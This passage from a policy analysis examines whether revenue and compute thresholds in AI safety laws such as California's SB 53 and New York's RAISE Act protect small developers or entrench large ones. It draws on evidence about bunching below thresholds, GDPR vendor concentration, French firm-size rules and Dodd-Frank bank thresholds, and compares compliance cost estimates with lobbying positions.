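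Liability law already applies to companies of every size, but a small company cannot pay for a large disaster. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets publishes a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a $100,000 safeguard that removed the danger would be worth buying. But the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could estimate the risk.

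Use-based law comes closest to what Newsom wanted in 2024, when he complained that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Rules about these uses can influence a hospital or a bank, but they add little against people who use ARTEX, since breaking into computers is already illegal. thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objects that once developers have built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on how people use it. Use-based rules work better where criminals depend on a legitimate business. For example, a law could require companies that make DNA to order to check each customer and each sequence, whichever model designed it.

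A law could also cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, regardless of its developer's size. Officials would have to test open-weight models before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. This may be possible, as UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before it was due to publish the weights. However, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and a week may be too short to find abilities that appear only after fine-tuning.

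Public defences help against every model, including foreign and stolen ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan want massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread, partly by giving defenders the best AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* summarises more immediate advice from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He says organisations should disconnect systems that do not need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups and take old systems offline if they cannot maintain them safely. He acknowledges that none of this is new. Organisations that have ignored the advice for years may need money, staff or a legal duty before they follow it.

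## Do size thresholds protect small firms or entrench large ones?

Legislators use size thresholds partly to keep small developers in the market. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is about the same for small and large companies. If writing a risk framework, testing models and paying an auditor costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion, 1 percent for one that earns $500 million and 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. A uniform rule therefore adds to the economies of scale that already favour large developers.

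If the cost of compliance drives small developers out, concentration rises. In a market where four large developers have 22 percent each and six start-ups have 2 percent each, the HHI is 4 × 22² + 6 × 2², or 1,960. If the start-ups close and their customers are split equally among the four large developers, the HHI rises to 4 × 25², or 2,500.

A threshold of $500 million in revenue would spare start-ups the cost of compliance, but it would also give a company just below the threshold a reason to stop growing. Economists have studied both effects in other industries.

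### Website suppliers under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, applies to companies of nearly every size. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied how it affected vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. A browser contacts these vendors when it opens a page, so outsiders can see which ones a site uses. The researchers used a program to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, in 14 rounds that started two days before enforcement began and ended in December. They calculated each vendor's market share from the number of websites that used it.

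The average website used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and about 15 percent fewer a week after it. Websites mostly kept the largest vendors, so the HHI rose from 146 to 171 (17 percent). Both HHI figures are low because they treat all the services as one market and because most sites use many vendors at once. In the narrower market for visitor statistics, the HHI rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's in 98.9 percent of cases. Concentration among all other vendors fell slightly.

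The effect was mostly short-lived. By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, as Johnson and colleagues also report in the version that Management Science published in 2023. But in advertising, the market regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6 percent fewer vendors than before and concentration was 6 percent higher.

It is hard to know how much of this the law caused. The study has no control group, because websites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. Vendor use had been growing before the deadline and might have kept growing without the law, so the comparison after one week is more reliable than the one after six months. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to small vendors because they saw little risk of punishment, in which case strict enforcement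 might have made the effect last longer.

The study also did not measure what vendors spent on compliance. Concentration rose because customers changed vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website might prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems legally safer. A size threshold removes a small company's compliance costs, but customers may still prefer a larger vendor for these reasons.

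### Why a company might stay small

Now suppose that the $5 million cost applies only above $500 million in revenue, and that before this cost a developer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. At $500 million in revenue, it makes $100 million in profit. At $510 million, it makes $102 million before the cost and $97 million after it. Its profit returns to $100 million only when revenue reaches $525 million, so at any revenue between $500 million and $525 million it makes less profit than it would at the threshold.

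The width of this band is the yearly cost divided by the profit margin on additional sales:

| Yearly cost above $500 million | Margin on additional sales | Revenue needed to recover the old profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $505 million |
| $5 million | 20% | $525 million |
| $5 million | 5% | $600 million |
| $50 million | 20% | $750 million |

Economists call it bunching when many companies stay just below a threshold to avoid a rule. They can use the amount of bunching to estimate how costly companies think the rule is.

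### French companies with 49 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, applied this method to French labour law, which requires a company to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, once it has 50 employees. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in French data from 1995 to 2007 there were too many companies just below 50 employees and too few just above. Beyond that gap, there were also fewer larger companies than the pattern among small ones would predict.

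Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their model, large companies hire fewer people because of this cost, which lowers wages. Small companies pay the lower wages without bearing the duties, so their profits rise by about 7 percent. Workers lose the most, but large companies lose too. The total loss is 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely.

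The threshold therefore protected small companies, but it also discouraged some of them from growing and may have discouraged invention. The American technology think tank ITIF (2021) cites a study of more than 150,000 French companies in which those with just under 50 employees innovated less because of the threshold.

However, some of the companies that reported 49 employees may have had more. Garicano and colleagues used the employee counts that companies declared on their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated the counts from payroll records, which employers can't easily manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold.

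Under-reporting also seems to have helped companies avoid the duties. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared number of employees passed 49, regardless of the number on the payroll. Trade unions could see the declared number online, and tax inspectors had little reason to check it because it did not affect a company's taxes. If companies avoided the duties by misreporting their size, the law did less damage to growth than the tax returns suggest.

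AI laws that rely on developers' own figures have a similar weakness. If many developers reported 0.98 × 10^26 operations, a regulator could not tell without inspecting their records whether they had trained smaller models or underreported the computation they used.

### American banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

Banks resemble AI developers more closely, because officials measure their size in money and check it regularly. After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties, such as yearly stress tests, on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter ones on banks with more than $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found unusually many banks just below both thresholds, but no such clusters before the act or at other round numbers such as $20 billion and $40 billion.

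Alvero and colleagues estimated from the size of the clusters that the duties starting at $10 billion in assets cost 0.41 percent of a bank's yearly profit, and those starting at $50 billion another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets and a profit of $800 million, the total is $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. The researchers mention evidence that the industry exaggerated its costs to obtain weaker rules, so legislators should also be careful with cost figures from AI companies.

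In their simulation, the largest banks gained market share even though they had the most duties. Medium-sized banks shrank to stay below the thresholds, and fewer small banks entered the market because they expected lower profits if they grew. An exemption can therefore help small companies today and still discourage them from challenging the largest ones later. But this result comes from a model of the banking market, not a direct comparison of market shares before and after the act.

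In 2019, regulators spread the duties over several thresholds by replacing the single category for banks above $50 billion with four categories. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, found that bunching decreased at the old $50 billion threshold and appeared just below $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks nevertheless grew past the new thresholds. Tiered obligations seem to spread the incentive to stay small across several thresholds rather than remove it.

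### Would AI developers stop growing?

French companies and American banks usually grow slowly, but successful AI developers grow quickly. A developer whose revenue grows ninefold a year goes from $500 million to $525 million in about eight days (ln(1.05) ÷ ln(9), or 0.022 years). The same increase takes 26 days for a company that doubles its revenue each year and about six months for one that grows by 10 percent a year.

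When a law counts revenue by calendar year, as California's does, a fast-growing company's revenue may jump past the band from one year to the next. Anthropic's yearly revenue, for example, was below the band in 2024 and far above it in 2025.

A young developer that slows its growth to stay under a revenue threshold also loses company value, not just this year's profit. If investors value a company at 20 times its revenue, giving up $25 million in sales to save $5 million a year in compliance costs would reduce its value by $500 million. Many developers already make losses, so they are not choosing their size to maximise current profit. Revenue thresholds are therefore unlikely to hold back the fastest-growing developers.

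Bunching just below a threshold is more plausible for established companies that grow slowly and for thresholds that can be avoided at little expense. A phone maker with $50 billion in revenue cannot get below California's revenue threshold, but it can stop a training run at 0.99 × 10^26 operations. It would give up 1 percent of the compute and avoid regulatory duties that would cost $5 million in this example. Bunching is therefore more likely in compute than in revenue, at least among companies that are content to stay behind the frontier.

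The affiliate rule could also influence who buys start-ups. Suppose a start-up has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns $50 million. If a manufacturer with $10 billion in revenue buys it, the start-up enters California's upper tier and the purchase brings a new $5 million cost. Google or Microsoft might pay much less, because existing large developers already have a framework and compliance staff. So the rule could slightly favour sales to companies already at the frontier. This is conjecture, and $5 million would matter little in a purchase worth billions.

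### What does compliance cost?

The $5 million is an assumption, and there seems to be no reliable published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis estimates costs to the state, such as enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no cost either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

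Most other estimates come from people who wanted stricter or weaker rules. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured stricter rules, estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft duties for foundation models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra full-time staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation and a quality management system.

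Rinehart (2025) criticized the RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes a similar exercise for a federal rule on reporting AI development, which also had an official figure.

| Rule | Estimate |
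|---|---|
| European Parliament's draft, model trained with 10^24 operations | €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment in the model |
| The same, 10^25 operations | €1 million, or 0.42% |
| The same, 10^26 operations | €1.4 million, or 0.07% |
| RAISE Act, version of June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 hours officially; 280 to 1,140 according to language models |

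Language model estimates in an AEI article put the first-year cost of complying with the RAISE Act at between $214,000 and $562,000, assuming $200 an hour. The estimates were based on the bill before New York's amendments, when it still required outside audits. They are weak evidence in any case because they don't draw on records of actual spending, and the article itself calls compliance cost estimates notoriously unreliable.

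In the European figures, the estimated cost of compliance rises by only about 70 percent when training compute rises a hundredfold, so compliance takes a larger share of a smaller developer's investment. That share also depends on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of buying chips, which a developer can use again for other models. If a developer instead rents chips for $2 an hour, as in earlier examples, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and €1 million for compliance is more than 7 percent of that. This would be a noticeable burden for a start-up, though not a prohibitive one.

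All these estimates are well below $5 million. At $1 million a year, the range in which a developer is worse off would run only from $500 million to $505 million, and a company growing ninefold a year would pass through that range in less than two days.

The estimates leave out some potentially much larger expenses, such as delaying a release or protecting model weights against a foreign government. Serious outside evaluation can also be expensive, and Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year. If a law required every developer with revenue above $500 million to spend that much, a company with a 20 percent margin would earn less than it did just below the threshold until its revenue reached $1.5 billion. Even with ninefold annual growth, that would take six months. A threshold that is harmless when developers only have to publish a framework could therefore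 be a real obstacle if legislators also required such audits.

### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. Critics of AI regulation suspect that large developers support safety rules because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot. David Sacks's attack on Anthropic's draft bill is the best-known example of this criticism.

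A large developer could profit from a uniform rule. Suppose that compliance costs each firm $5 million, that this drives out ten start-ups with $20 million each in revenue, and that one large developer wins half of their sales. It gains $100 million in revenue and, at a 20 percent margin, $20 million in profit. After paying its own compliance cost, it is $15 million better off.

If the same rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the ten start-ups stay in business, and the large developer pays $5 million without winning any of their customers. This is the main reply to the capture argument. The laws and proposals that Anthropic has supported put their heaviest duties on companies of its own size, so a wish to get rid of small start-ups would be an unlikely reason for its support.

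But a threshold does not remove every selfish reason to support regulation. A large developer may worry more about a challenger with $600 million in revenue than about a start-up with $20 million. The challenger would be above the threshold, and the cost would be 0.8 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.025 percent for a developer that earns $20 billion.

The difference grows if legislators copy what the leading developers already do. Rinehart reports that Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, defended it by arguing that most AI companies would have to change little. Those companies would spend almost nothing extra, while a challenger might have to hire staff and write its procedures from scratch. Large developers may also want a federal law mainly because it would override state laws or reassure customers and investors. Critics can look for such benefits in the text of a bill, but a company's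 motives are hard to prove or disprove.

### Who lobbies for what

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has campaigned since 2024 for "Little Tech", its name for start-ups, and argues that established companies use regulation to keep newcomers out. It wants legislators to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how companies develop models. The firm has invested in many small companies, but also in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, so it would gain from lighter rules for large developers too. In 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in funding Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

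Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and have no direct duties under the laws for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers. These start-ups still have an interest in the rules, because they need affordable access to the models that frontier developers sell or give away.

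Developers of open-weight models have a different objection. Before New York amended the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* argued that these developers cannot control what other people do with a model after release. The bill would have required them to assess a wide range of later uses and barred them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk". A revenue threshold does not answer this objection, because even a rich developer cannot supervise weights that anyone can download. IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, so its campaign also served two very large companies.

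The large laboratories lobby for different policies. Meta has supported campaigns against state rules that Anthropic might have accepted. Anthropic and OpenAI both want a federal standard but disagree on when it should preempt state law.

Public-interest groups generally argue that complying with the duties costs little compared with the risks. The Future Society's cost estimates were so low that it recommended binding rules for models trained with as few as 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends an earlier version of California's bill against the charge that it would harm start-ups. It cites estimates that a training run covered by the bill would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage company. Such groups do not sell AI models, but they usually depend on donors who share their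 concerns, and a new law would give them more influence over developers.

### Costs for customers

Companies above a threshold may pass some of their costs on to customers. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the Dodd–Frank duties raised lending rates by 0.046 percent and reduced lending by 0.065 percent. The output of companies that depend on bank loans fell by 0.02 percent. These effects are small, but they reached many businesses that the act did not regulate.

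The act also capped the fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets could charge shops for debit card payments. *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank critical of such thresholds, reports that these banks' revenue from the fees fell by about 52 percent. The share of bank accounts without a monthly charge fell from 76 percent in 2009 to about 38 percent in 2013. Some of that change may have had other causes, as banks were still recovering from the financial crisis. A price cap also takes away far more revenue than a duty to publish a safety framework.

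If a frontier developer with $5 billion in revenue passed a $5 million compliance cost on to its customers, a $100,000 bill would rise by about $100. Paperwork could burden customers more. A developer that must report safety incidents may require its customers to explain how they use its models, or to report problems to it quickly. A five-person start-up would then do some of the compliance work for a law that exempts it.

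Laws on the use of AI can cost customers much more, because they regulate the customers directly. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) again used language models, this time to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions that seriously affect people. He estimated $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. The bill's definitions were so broad that the State Water Board warned they could cover Excel workbooks. The estimate is as uncertain as his figures for the RAISE Act, but AB 1018 would have applied to far more companies.

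### Regulation as a mark of quality

Being regulated can also have a commercial benefit. A hospital choosing between two models may put more trust in the one whose developer must publish a risk framework and submit to audits. The hospital's lawyers may also find that choice easier to defend if something goes wrong. Start-ups below the threshold would then lose sales because they were exempt.

The GDPR study is compatible with this, since websites tended to keep the largest vendors after the law took effect. But the websites may simply have thought Google's products were better. The bank study suggests that any such benefit was limited. Alvero and colleagues treat their cost figures as net of whatever value the rules had for the banks, and banks near the thresholds still preferred to avoid the rules.

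A developer with a 20 percent margin would need $25 million in additional sales to pay for $5 million in compliance. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is a 5 percent increase, so it might gladly accept the duties before the law required it to. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to more than double its sales. It could afford a cheaper signal to customers, such as the model report that California already requires from every frontier developer. Customers could compare that report with a large developer's, but the start-up would have no audited framework to show them.
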